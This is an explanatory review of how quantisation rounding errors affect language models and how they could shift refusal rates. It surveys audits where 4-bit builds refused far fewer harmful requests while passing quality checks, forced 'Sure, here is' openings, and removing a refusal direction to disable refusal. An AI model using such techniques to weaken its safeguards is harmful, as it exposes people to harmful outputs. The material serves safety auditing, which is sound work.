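Rounding to nearest gives an average error of zero only over many values spread evenly between grid points. One-sided errors still arise where an output depends on few weights, where a value lies beyond the end of the grid, and where each stored level is the average of the values it replaces. Processors also drop bits while adding, and some patterns in the data make sums round repeatedly in the same direction. In language models, most of these errors are much smaller than ordinary 4-bit rounding noise or also occur in the unquantised model. The main exceptions come from how MXFP4 treats the largest value in a block and from the shrinkage of cached activations at very low bit widths. None of the studies below measured refusals, so the effect of these errors on safety behaviour is untested.

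### Mean shift in a layer's output

If rounding changes the weights behind one of a layer's outputs by ε₁, ε₂ and so on, that output's average over many inputs changes by

mean shift = ε₁ × (mean of *x*₁) + ε₂ × (mean of *x*₂) + …

These fixed errors average roughly zero across the whole layer, but those for a single output rarely sum to exactly zero. If the inputs have a nonzero mean, that output's average shifts up or down by a fixed amount. Different outputs shift in different directions, whereas floor shifts them all the same way.

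Researchers first studied this shift in small image classifiers. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) converted MobileNetV2, a classifier designed for phones, to 8 bits. In some of MobileNetV2's layers, each output depends on only nine weights. The conversion reduced its accuracy from 71.72% to 0.12%, no better than guessing. Their remedy, bias correction, calculates the mean shift of each output and subtracts it from a constant the layer already adds to that output. This alone raised accuracy to 52.02%.

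Much of the remaining loss came from using one step size for a whole layer, even though the weights for different outputs had very different ranges. When Nagel and colleagues evened out the ranges first, the 8-bit model reached 70.92% accuracy, and bias correction added only 0.27 points. The correction mattered more after clipping, which always reduces magnitudes. Clipping the unquantised network's weights to between −15 and 15 lowered its accuracy to 67.06%, and bias correction restored it to 71.15%.

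*Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (Finkelstein, Almog and Grobman, 2019) explains why narrow layers suffer most. The sum of *k* independent rounding errors grows in proportion to √*k*. If the layer's output grows in proportion to *k*, the mean shift relative to the output falls as 1/√*k*. An output computed from 4,096 weights would then have a relative shift about 21 times smaller than one computed from nine.

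In a language model, the output probably grows more slowly than *k*, because positive and negative weights partly cancel. Take the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 inputs of mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, whose outputs vary by about 170 steps. Under rounding to nearest, the typical mean shift is

0.1 × √(4,096 / 12) ≈ 1.8 steps

This shift is about 1% of the output's normal variation. It is small here because the input's mean is small compared with its variation, not because the layer is wide, and it would also be about 1% with 64 inputs. An input that is always large and positive would cause a bigger shift. GPTQ would reduce that shift, because it tries to minimise output error, which includes any constant shift.

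A mean shift can greatly reduce accuracy when the inputs have a clear mean. Urban (2026), in *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?*, studied an image classifier with about 20,000 weights. Rounding to nearest at 4 bits lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 60.4%. The mean shift was 7% to 11% of the normal variation in the outputs and made up about 40% of the squared error. Bias correction removed that part of the error and raised accuracy to 75.3%.

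Rounding some weights to the second-nearest step instead of the nearest can also prevent most of the shift. In this network, weights come in 3 × 3 groups called kernels, each applied to nine neighbouring points of an image. Neighbouring points usually have similar values, so a kernel's output error depends mainly on the sum of its nine rounding errors. Suppose that sum is +1.35 steps, and rounding to nearest has turned a weight of 1.55 steps into 2. Rounding this weight down to 1 instead reduces the sum to +0.35, while the weight's own error grows only from 0.45 to 0.55 in size.

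Balancing every kernel in this way removed about 90% of the squared error due to the mean shift, and accuracy rose to 77.8%. GPTQ and AdaRound, which use sample images, reached 80.7%. Urban was testing whether a language model could find such a repair by reading the weights as text. Claude Opus 5.5 worked through the kernels without any tools, and its version scored 77.95%.

Kernel balancing doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the inputs to their layers have no spatial order that would make neighbours similar. Bias correction could, but many language models, including Llama, have no additive constants in most of their layers, so a program would have to add them.

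### Clipping by MXFP4's block scales

MXFP4 has a more predictable error, which makes the largest values too small. Its grid ends at 6, and because a block's scale must be a power of two, the largest value rarely lands exactly on that end. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M2XFP*, give the standard rule for choosing the scale, in which the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number:

scale = 2^⌊log₂(largest magnitude / 4)⌋

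Divided by this scale, the largest magnitude lies between 4 and 8. If it is 7.5, the format clips it to 6, a loss of one fifth. An alternative rule rounds the exponent up and uses the end of the grid as its reference:

scale = 2^⌈log₂(largest magnitude / 6)⌉

For the same block, this doubles the scale. The largest value becomes 3.75 and rounds to 4, which represents 8 in the original units. The larger scale also doubles the gaps between levels, so the smaller values in the block lose precision.

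| Largest value, in units of the standard scale | Stored under the standard rule | Stored when the scale rounds up |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 7.5 | 6 | 8 |

The two rules choose different scales only if the largest value exceeds 6 in these units. This would happen in about 42% of blocks if the largest values were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Under the same assumption, the standard rule stores the largest value about 6% too small on average, and the alternative about 1% too small.

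The error on the largest value in each block matters a great deal. When Hu and colleagues kept only that value at 16 bits in a Llama 3 model, MXFP4's perplexity came close to that of NVFP4, which has finer scales. But this removed all of the error on the largest value, including ordinary rounding in both directions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of clipping.

Limited evidence from training also favours rounding the scale up. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, compared the two directions in preliminary training runs and found that rounding up worked better for activations and for gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. Its downward rule also shrinks the largest values more than the standard one does, because it places the end of the grid at the power of two below the largest value.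 If the largest value were 7.5, the rule would store it as 4. Its poor performance is therefore little evidence against the standard rule.

Hu treated weights differently. The program starts with the larger scale for a tile of 32 × 32 weights, and halves it if the largest weight is below 87% of the top of the grid. Halving the scale clips the largest weights but gives all the others finer steps. The best choice of scale may therefore differ between weights and activations.

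Testers have measured refusals in MXFP4 builds, but comparing a build with its original cannot show how much of any change in refusals comes from clipping and how much from ordinary rounding. To separate the two, testers would need two builds of the same model that differ only in their scale rule.

### Shrinkage by codebooks that minimise squared error

Some methods use a codebook, a list of levels chosen to minimise the average squared error. Each level is then the average of the values it replaces. For a bell curve with variance 1, the best one-bit codebook has levels −0.80 and 0.80. It rounds both 0.1 and 2 to 0.80. The errors average zero, but they depend on the size of the value, which shrinks the result of any calculation that multiplies the stored values by other numbers.

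The shrinkage follows from a short calculation. Let *x* be an original value and *q* its stored level. Because *q* is the average of the values it replaces, the average of *q* × *x* equals the average of *q*². The squared error is then

*D* = average of (*x* − *q*)² = 1 − average of *q*²

and so

average of *q* × *x* = 1 − *D*

Without quantisation this average would be 1. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) applies such codebooks to whole vectors, mainly those in the key-value cache. It first rotates each vector at random, which gives the entries roughly a bell-curve distribution whatever their original values were. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries in two vectors. After rotation and quantisation, the inner product averages 1 − *D* times its true value. At one bit, this factor is 2/π, or about 0.64, for long vectors.

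The factors in the table come from the more precise squared errors calculated in *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (Ann, Lee and Oh, 2026). The last two columns give the mean squared error in the inner product for two methods that remove the shrinkage. Both columns assume vectors of length 1, and their figures have to be divided by approximately the number of entries in each vector.

| Bits | Squared error *D* | Factor 1 − *D* | Error of TurboQuant's unbiased version | Error of EDEN's unbiased version |
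|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.0345 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.0358 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.99 | 0.047 | 0.0096 |

In the cache, shrinkage flattens the model's attention. The model computes how much each earlier token counts by taking inner products with cached vectors and exponentiating these scores. If one token's score exceeds another's by 5, the first counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much. At 3 bits, the difference shrinks to 4.83 and the ratio to about 125. At 2 bits, the ratio is about 83. The shrinkage has this flattening effect on every prompt, and the number of bits determines its average size, much as it does when truncation darkens a colour.

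TurboQuant's unbiased version stores the vector with one bit fewer per entry and uses the freed bit for a correction. It calculates the remainder that the stored vector leaves out, multiplies it by a random matrix, and keeps only the signs of the results and the remainder's length. It uses these to estimate the missing part of the inner product, and the estimate is right on average.

Multiplying the stored vector by a number slightly greater than one also removes the shrinkage. Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, point out that their earlier method, EDEN, does this, calculating the factor for each vector from the original and stored versions. In their experiments, EDEN with 2 bits was more accurate than TurboQuant's unbiased version with 3 bits. They have an interest in the comparison, but the calculations by Ann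 and colleagues agree with them.

Rescaling raises the squared error from *D* to *D*/(1 − *D*), an increase of 57% at one bit but only about 1% at four. Zandieh and colleagues report no loss of quality with a cache at 3.5 bits per value and a slight loss at 2.5. Their tests covered finding facts in long texts and other long-context tasks.

This shrinkage doesn't apply in the same way to the common 4-bit weight formats. On an evenly spaced grid with fine steps and no clipping, the rounding error is almost uncorrelated with the value, so inner products keep their size on average. NF4 has uneven levels, but its designers did not place them to minimise squared error, so the factor 1 − *D* is not exact for it.

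### Truncation inside the processor

Even if the conversion program rounds every weight to nearest, the processor may truncate when it calculates with them. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, add several products at once. They first align the products' binary digits with those of the largest product, then drop any digits that extend too far to the right.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rule by feeding the circuits chosen numbers. In each test, two products, 1 and −1, cancel, so only a tiny third product can affect the result. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, a third product of −2⁻²⁵ gave 0, whereas rounding down would have given −2⁻²⁴. A third product of 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ gave 2⁻²⁴, so the circuit had dropped the smaller part instead of rounding up. Together these results indicate truncation toward zero.

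The circuit truncates each product before the addition, so its result can differ from the exact sum rounded toward zero. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) found this difference with an automated theorem prover in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*. If the exact sum is 1 − 2⁻³⁰, the circuit drops the small negative product and returns 1, which is too large. Rounding the exact sum toward zero would give a number just below 1.

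In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) measured how many binary digits the circuits keep after the point. They checked their software models against real processors on millions of random inputs.

| Processor | Digits kept, 16-bit inputs | Products added at once, 16-bit inputs | Digits kept, 8-bit floating-point inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 23 | 4 | not supported |
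| A100 | 24 | 8 | not supported |
| H100 | 25 | 16 | 13 |
| B200 | 25 | 16 | 25 |

With 16-bit inputs, the effect is tiny. On an H100, each product loses less than 2⁻²⁵ of the largest term, or about 0.000003%. A sum of 4,096 products takes 256 rounds of addition, and the circuit also truncates the result of each round to 32-bit precision. Even if all the losses had the same sign, they would total less than 0.02% of the largest number in the calculation. In the earlier example, rounding the weights to 4 bits produced noise equal to about 11% of the output's variation, several hundred times as much.

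Truncation also affects the original model when it runs on the same processor. A 4-bit build with 16-bit activations normally expands its weights to 16 bits before multiplying, so it uses the same circuits as the original. Any effect of truncation on refusals would then occur in both models and largely cancel out in a comparison between them.

The H100's native 8-bit instruction is an exception, because it keeps only 13 digits. Each product can lose up to 2⁻¹³, or 0.012%, of the largest term. If 4,096 products all had the same sign and lost half that much on average, the total loss would be a quarter of the largest term. If the signs were mixed, the losses would mostly cancel, as they do when weights are truncated toward zero. An 8-bit build on an H100 could therefore have a one-sided error that its 16-bit original lacks. The B200 keeps 25 digits for 8-bit inputs as well, which removes most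 of the difference.

Some AMD matrix cores, the equivalent circuits in AMD's processors, round down instead of toward zero. Rounding down lowers both positive and negative products, so the losses do not cancel. The effect would still be small with a similar number of digits. A circuit that kept 24 digits would lose an average of about 0.01% of the largest term over 4,096 products.

### One-sided errors caused by the data

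Rounding to nearest can also err in one direction because of the particular numbers a program adds. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced a known training failure to this cause. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using flash attention, a fast way to calculate attention. The calculation used BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. Training went normally at first, then the model's error suddenly grew very large.

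Flash attention subtracts the largest score from every score before exponentiating. A token with the largest score therefore gets a provisional weight of exactly e⁰ = 1, and tokens with lower scores get less. If two tokens tie for the largest score, both get 1. The program multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds the results and rounds the total to BF16.

A small example shows how the rounding becomes one-sided. BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, but those between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart. Suppose the two tied tokens contribute −1 and −1.0078125. Their sum, −2.0078125, lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, −2 and −2.015625. The usual rule for ties rounds half of such sums up and half down. But the other tokens also contribute a little, and if their values are mostly negative, they push the total just past the halfway point, so it always rounds to −2.015625.

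When the two main contributions sum to a number already on the grid, rounding discards the small remainder. The error is then either about −0.008 or almost zero, and averages about −0.004. The rounding rule is symmetric, but the data almost never produce an error of +0.008 to balance the negative ones.

During training, these errors affected the calculation of the weight updates. One step of that calculation multiplies each entry of the attention output by its gradient and adds the products. In the features responsible, the output was repeatedly too negative and the gradient was also usually negative, so the sum came out too high. The resulting errors in the weight updates pointed in similar directions across tokens and training steps, so they accumulated instead of cancelling.

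Qiu and Yao changed one part of the program at a time and traced the training failure to the rounding of the attention output. Flash attention normally processes text in blocks, but training still failed when they removed the division into blocks. Using ordinary attention in only the second layer prevented the failure. Training also remained stable when they calculated the affected sum with an equivalent formula that does not use the attention output, or when they calculated that output at 32 bits.

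Their fix makes the program subtract a larger number from the scores when several tie for the largest, so that every provisional weight is below 1. In exact arithmetic, the final attention weights stay the same, because the program later divides by the sum of the provisional weights. With the fix, the products no longer fall into the pattern that caused the one-sided rounding, and training remained stable.

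The failure depended on thousands of updates that each added a similar error to the weights. A finished model's weights no longer change, so the error cannot build up in them this way. If the original model and its quantised build both run flash attention in BF16, both are exposed to the same kind of rounding error.

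## How does an error in the weights become a change in refusals?

A model refuses a request when it favours refusing over complying, and a weight error changes the outcome if it reverses that preference. Whether a small error makes refusal more or less likely depends mainly on which weights it raises and which it lowers. Errors that favour neither refusing nor complying can still change the refusal rate, because they tend to move it towards 50%.

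### The margin between refusing and complying

The margin is a measure of how strongly a model favours one decision over its alternative. For refusals,

*m* = log P(refusing) − log P(complying)

If refusing is twice as likely as complying, *m* = log 2 ≈ 0.69. A model that always picks the more likely option refuses whenever *m* is above zero.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible refusal, so researchers use approximate measures. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares the likelihoods of one refusal and one helpful reply to the same prompt. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) looks only at the next word and compares eight words typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here". *Steering to Say No* (2026) compares refusal words with all other words.

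These stand-ins are rough. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability that Llama-3.2-3B begins its reply with "I can't", which is how about 88% of its refusals start. When a refused request was paired with a fulfilled one, this probability was higher for the refused request only 76% of the time.

### Why the first words matter

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A response is likely to become a refusal if it begins with "I can't" and an answer if it begins with "Sure, here is". In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opens the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers, according to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). The compliant answers most often open with "The" or "To".

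A change in one early token can therefore decide the whole reply. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* examined replies in which a 4-bit cache turned a refusal into compliance, and located where each first diverged from the original. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all 465 such replies diverged at the first token. Mistral-7B had 50, of which 8% diverged at the first token, 74% at tokens 2 to 10 and the rest later.

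Kaya instead made every reply start with "Sure, here is". Without this fixed opening, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B had complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 points less often than the original. With it, the difference on the same prompts was −1.3 points, well within chance, so on these prompts quantisation had changed how the model began its replies.

### The gradient term and the curvature term

Let *E* be the list of errors in all the weights. For small errors, the margin on a given prompt changes by approximately

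change in *m* ≈ *g*·*E* + ½ *E*ᵀ*HE*

The gradient *g* contains one slope per weight, which is how fast the margin rises as that weight increases. The gradient term *g*·*E* multiplies each weight's error by its slope and sums the results. The matrix *H* contains the curvature, which is how the slopes change as the weights change.

Suppose an error ε in a single weight changes the margin by 2ε − 10ε². An error of +0.05 raises the margin by 0.10 through the gradient term and lowers it by 0.025 through the curvature term, a net change of +0.075. An error of −0.05 changes the margin by −0.10 − 0.025 = −0.125. The two errors average zero, so their gradient terms cancel, but the curvature term is −0.025 for both, so the margin falls by 0.025 on average.

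The same happens with many weights. If their errors are independent, average zero and have the variance *s*²/12 of rounding to nearest, the gradient term averages zero and the curvature term averages

(*s*²/24) × (sum of the curvatures of the individual weights)

If that sum is negative on most harmful prompts, rounding tends to weaken refusals whether individual weights are rounded up or down. This could happen if safety training has left the model near a peak of the margin, where most changes to the weights reduce it.

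In any one build the errors are fixed, so the gradient term has the same sign every time the model reads the same prompt. The number of bits does not determine that sign. For example, a weight of 0.34 rounds down to 0.3 on a grid with step 0.1 (an error of −0.04) but up to 0.4 on a grid with step 0.2 (an error of +0.06). If raising this weight favours refusing, the error on the finer grid weakens refusal and the error on the coarser grid strengthens it. Removing one bit roughly doubles the typical size of the gradient term and quadruples that of the curvature term, but it also changes which of the model's billions of weights are rounded up and which are rounded down.

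Each prompt has its own gradient. If the gradients of different prompts had nothing in common, one build's errors would raise some margins and lower others, producing churn but little shift. A large shift requires the gradients to share a component, so that the same errors move many margins in the same direction. In Kaya's mirrored-error experiment, reversing the rounding error also reversed the estimated shifts, which suggests that the gradient term dominates in the builds that shifted.

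### Why ordinary quality checks can miss the gradient term

Many quantisation methods leave out the gradient term when they estimate damage to the training loss, because they assume the gradient is close to zero at the end of training. Qin, Li and colleagues dispute this assumption in *First-Order Error Matters*. There is even less reason to assume a near-zero gradient for the refusal margin, since the margin on a particular prompt can change steeply with the weights even when the model's average loss is at a minimum.

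Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the build and the original agree and positive otherwise. Its gradient is therefore zero at the point of agreement, and it grows with the square of a small error. The margin changes in direct proportion to the error, as Felicio (2026) explains in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. Halving the error halves the change in the margin but cuts the divergence to a quarter, so a build can have a divergence close to zero even though its margins have moved noticeably.

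*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) tested how reliable such expansions are. When the rounding error of Qwen3-8B was scaled from one eighth of its real size to full size, the divergence grew almost exactly with the square of the error's size. In OLMo-2-7B at 4 bits, higher-order terms contributed about 22% of the divergence. The expansion was least reliable in a mixture-of-experts model, where a small error can send a token to different experts and change the output abruptly.

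Lu and Ni found that rounding errors in Qwen3-32B can line up with a gradient. Quantising one matrix in the last layer to 4 bits caused a divergence of 196 nats per 256-token text (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), compared with 27 for quantising all the other matrices together. Errors in two of the matrix's 25,600 input columns explained about 91% of the excess over what independent errors would have produced. Neither the weights nor the errors looked unusual by themselves, and stochastic rounding of the same matrix removed the alignment. A rounding error can therefore look random without behaving like random noise. However, Lu and Ni measured probabilities of text, not refusals, and the aligned error had no consistent sign across texts.

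### How symmetric noise changes a rate

Suppose that quantisation adds noise to each margin and that this noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the original margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the noise follows one with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the refusal rate after quantisation is

Φ(μ / √(τ² + σ²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With μ = 2 and τ = 1, the original refuses Φ(2) = 97.7% of requests. Noise with σ = 1 lowers this to Φ(1.41) = 92.1%.

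| Original refusal rate | Rate with noise | Prompts that change to compliance | Prompts that change to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 92.1% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 50.0% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.3% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

The refusal rate falls in the top row because the original model refuses nearly all the prompts, so far more of them can change from refused to fulfilled than the reverse. The few prompts that the original fulfilled are each more likely to change, because they lie close to the boundary, and more than a third of them become refusals. When the original refusal rate is 50%, equal numbers change in each direction, so a quarter of all decisions change but the rate stays the same.

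If the top row describes blunt harmful requests and the bottom row harmless ones, the same symmetric noise makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. A tester who measured only harmful requests would see only the loss of safety, even though the noise is not biased towards compliance.

The effect shrinks quickly as the noise gets smaller. In the reward models described below, the noise under NF4 ranged from 0.34 times the spread of the margins in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.10 times in the largest. If refusal margins had the same ratios, the 97.7% rate would fall by about 0.6 and 0.05 percentage points respectively. Shifting every margin towards compliance by 0.34 times the spread would lower the 97.7% rate by 2.6 points and a 50% rate by 13 points.

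Noise of this kind doesn't explain Kaya's result for Llama-3.2-3B. The original model complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, whereas noise should have moved the rate slightly towards 50%. If the margins follow a bell curve, a drop this large requires all of them to shift towards refusal by about a quarter of their standard deviation. Noise could produce the drop only if the margins were very unevenly spread around the boundary.

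### Testing the noise model on reward models

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the noise model on reward models, which score replies so that a program can choose the better one. Their margin is the difference between the scores of two replies, and a decision flips when quantisation changes its sign. They took σ to be the standard deviation of the changes in these differences. The model then predicts

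P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*| / σ)

which is 50% at the boundary, 16% one noise unit away and 2.3% two units away.

Across 30 settings combining eight reward models with four 4-bit quantisers, 88.9% to 100% of flips fell within two noise units of the boundary. The formula was less accurate about the number of flips, which it overestimated in every setting, typically by 20 to 45%.

Larger models flipped less because fewer of their decisions were close. Under NF4, 24.9% of comparisons lay within two noise units in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model, compared with 7.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Flips could also cancel out, leaving accuracy almost unchanged. NF4 changed 119 of 2,985 decisions in a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model, but 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

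The formula predicted too few flips in two of six settings with generative judges, which are language models asked which of two replies is better. For Qwen2.5-3B with rounding to nearest, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of the flipped decisions had margins of three to five noise units, where almost none would flip if the noise followed a bell curve. A chat model's refusals and a generative judge's verdicts both depend on next-token probabilities, so refusals resemble those verdicts more than they resemble a reward model's scores. This failure therefore matters more for refusals than the formula's 30 successes do.

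The noise model also does not predict the direction of a shift. Shewale and colleagues gave the reward models wrong but persuasive solutions to maths problems. Quantising to the same 4-bit format, NF4, made one family of models easier to fool, with 73 harmful flips against 35 helpful ones, and another harder to fool, with 13 against 41.

### Close calls in other models

Other studies also find that most flips occur on questions where the original model was unsure of its answer. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the flips in an NVFP4 build, 90% in a Q4_K_M build and all of them in a Q8_0 build. The NVFP4 build still flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

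*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined models that fill in several tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With 4-bit weights and activations, near ties flipped 47% of the time in one model and 51% in another, close to the 50% expected if the noise had no preferred direction. Felicio found the same balance in ordinary next-token choices, where a median of 50.4% of the shifts at close calls went against the original choice across 372 compressed or perturbed copies. A median of 1.16% of tokens were exact ties even in the original, because 16-bit arithmetic also rounds the scores to a limited set of values. Any error can decide the outcome of these ties.

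Balance across ordinary tokens doesn't establish balance for refusals. A small set of related decisions can move together while thousands of unrelated ones cancel.

*QuantiBias* (2026) applies the noise model to safety training and argues that refusals of overtly harmful requests survive because they have wide margins. Under the formula, a refusal with a margin of four noise units flips about 3 times in 100,000. Jailbreak prompts probably have narrower margins, since they are designed to bring the model close to complying. Razan and Shivam (2026), whose study Kaya summarises, compared random weight noise with real 4-bit rounding using the first token of the reply. The refusals that were weakest in the original model were the ones that flipped, as the noise model predicts, but random noise predicted fewer flips than rounding caused.

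### Do margins shrink or move down?

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 language models and proposed a different account in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), their account is that quantisation turns a margin *m* into roughly *c* × *m* + *b*, with *c* usually below one.

Shrinkage alone can't flip a decision, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. But it makes the remaining errors more likely to flip one. In the earlier example, noise lowered refusals from 97.7% to 92.1%. If the margins also shrink by 30%, the same noise lowers the rate to 87.4%. A rate that starts at 50% still doesn't change.

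Khan and Tiwari tested the formula on Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters that chooses among named options instead of writing text. They fitted the line to half of 1,494 items and predicted the flips on the other half.

| Bits | Slope *c* | Offset *b* | Standard deviation of the remaining error | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
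| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

The slope stayed close to one while the offset decreased, so these margins fell by a constant amount instead of shrinking in proportion. The fitted line predicted flip rates to within 1.3 points.

Khan and Tiwari measured the margin of whichever option the original model had chosen, so this downward offset does not favour any particular answer. If a similar offset applied to refusals, it would weaken decisions to refuse and to comply equally, pulling the refusal rate towards 50% much as noise does.

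Symmetric noise may have caused part of the offset. The margin compares the chosen option with its best rival, and when there are several rivals, the best one after noise is added tends to be one that the noise raised, which lowers the margin. With two equally strong rivals and independent noise of standard deviation σ, the better one gains 0.56σ on average. Khan and Tiwari also stored probabilities in a way that capped margins at about 9.2, so a margin at the cap could fall but not rise.

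Shewale and colleagues found real shrinkage in some reward models under rounding to nearest, but allowing for a slope and an offset improved predictions of new flips in only 17 of 30 settings. The form of the change seems to vary with the model and the quantiser. Under noise, proportional shrinkage or Laya's kind of offset, a refusal rate near 50% should barely move if the margins are evenly spread around the boundary. A large shift from such a rate suggests that many refusal margins moved in the same direction.

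### The refusal direction

The way models represent refusal suggests how that could happen. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, a long list of activations that runs through the whole network. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in this stream mediates refusal. Researchers usually find it by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. On a given prompt, a model's activations can lie more or less far along this direction, and removing their component along it largely disables refusal. Kaya used a copy altered in this way to write the compliant openings for the forced-start tests.

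Since many prompts share the refusal direction, an error that moves activations along it would change many margins at once. One possible source is the mean shift in a layer's outputs, which would push every prompt's activations the same way if it had a component along that direction.

Quantisation appears to leave the refusal direction intact. Kaya cites a 2025 study by Chhabra and Khalili in which the directions before and after 8-bit and AWQ quantisation had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical. However, quantisation can change how far the model's state lies along that direction.

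Kaya measured each model's position along the refusal direction just before the model continued its reply. When the reply was forced to open compliantly, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B lay 0.80 units lower than the original and produced more harmful content. An MXFP4 build lay 0.61 units lower but did not produce more harmful content. On jailbreak prompts with no forced opening, the first build lay 1.42 units lower, but its compliance did not change significantly. Across 15 builds and control models of Qwen2.5-3B, position and compliance had a correlation of −0.44, which could be due to chance. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation across 14 was −0.54, which was barely significant. Movement along the refusal direction may be part of the mechanism, but it predicts behaviour poorly.

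### What random changes to the weights do

In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random change typically has only about one fifty-fifth of its length along any chosen direction. This fits the finding in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng et al., 2024) that random weight perturbations leave a model's average safety intact within a basin around the original weights. Stronger noise does cause harm. Kaya cites two studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which noise added to activations or weights eroded safety training, though neither matched the noise to a quantiser's error.

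The basin describes the average effect of random changes to the weights, but a quantised file contains one particular change. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) shows how much the particular change can matter, using a preference that a model had absorbed from training data without being taught it openly. Its experiments kept the sizes of the rounding errors in each group of weights and altered only their signs or positions. Depending on the arrangement, the preference ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its strength in the 16-bit model.

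## What have audits of quantised models found about refusals?

Audits have found that quantising a model does not consistently raise or lower its refusal rate. Storing the weights at 8 bits usually changes the rate by less than three percentage points. At 4 bits most builds also change little, but some refuse far fewer harmful requests and a few refuse more. At 2 bits refusals of harmful requests usually fall, often because the whole model has stopped working properly. Most of the evidence concerns weights, with less on the key-value cache and very little on activations.

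### Quantised weights

The early audits disagreed. Hong and colleagues (2024) studied the trustworthiness of compressed models in general. *Silent Alarm* reports that they found moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. A year later, Kharinaev and colleagues scored 66 quantised variants with a judge model they had checked against human labels. According to Kaya, no method was consistently safest. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*, found that quantisation consistently made models less safe.

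Kadadekar reported the largest drops in refusals. The audit covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format (six baselines and 45 quantised builds). Kadadekar looked for builds that would pass a quality check despite refusing much less than their baseline. To qualify, a build had to show a fall in refusals of at least ten points, while its BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply matches a reference answer in meaning, improved or fell by no more than two points.

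Nine builds met both conditions, including seven of the eleven made with AWQ or GPTQ. The table gives the change in their refusal rates, in percentage points. A dash means no build of that kind met both conditions.

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 | −68.2 | −13.6 (Q3_K_S) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 | −20.9 | – |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 | −12.3 | – |
| Phi-2 | – | −55.5 | – |
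| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | −12.3 (Q2_K) |

These figures come from a direct measure of refusal, which apparently detects typical refusal phrases. Kadadekar also had a judge model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, label the replies. By its labels, the largest change was 56.8 points among AWQ builds and 51.4 among GPTQ builds. The GGUF builds changed much less, by at most 2.73 points for Q4_K_M, 8.2 for Q3_K_S and 16.4 for Q2_K.

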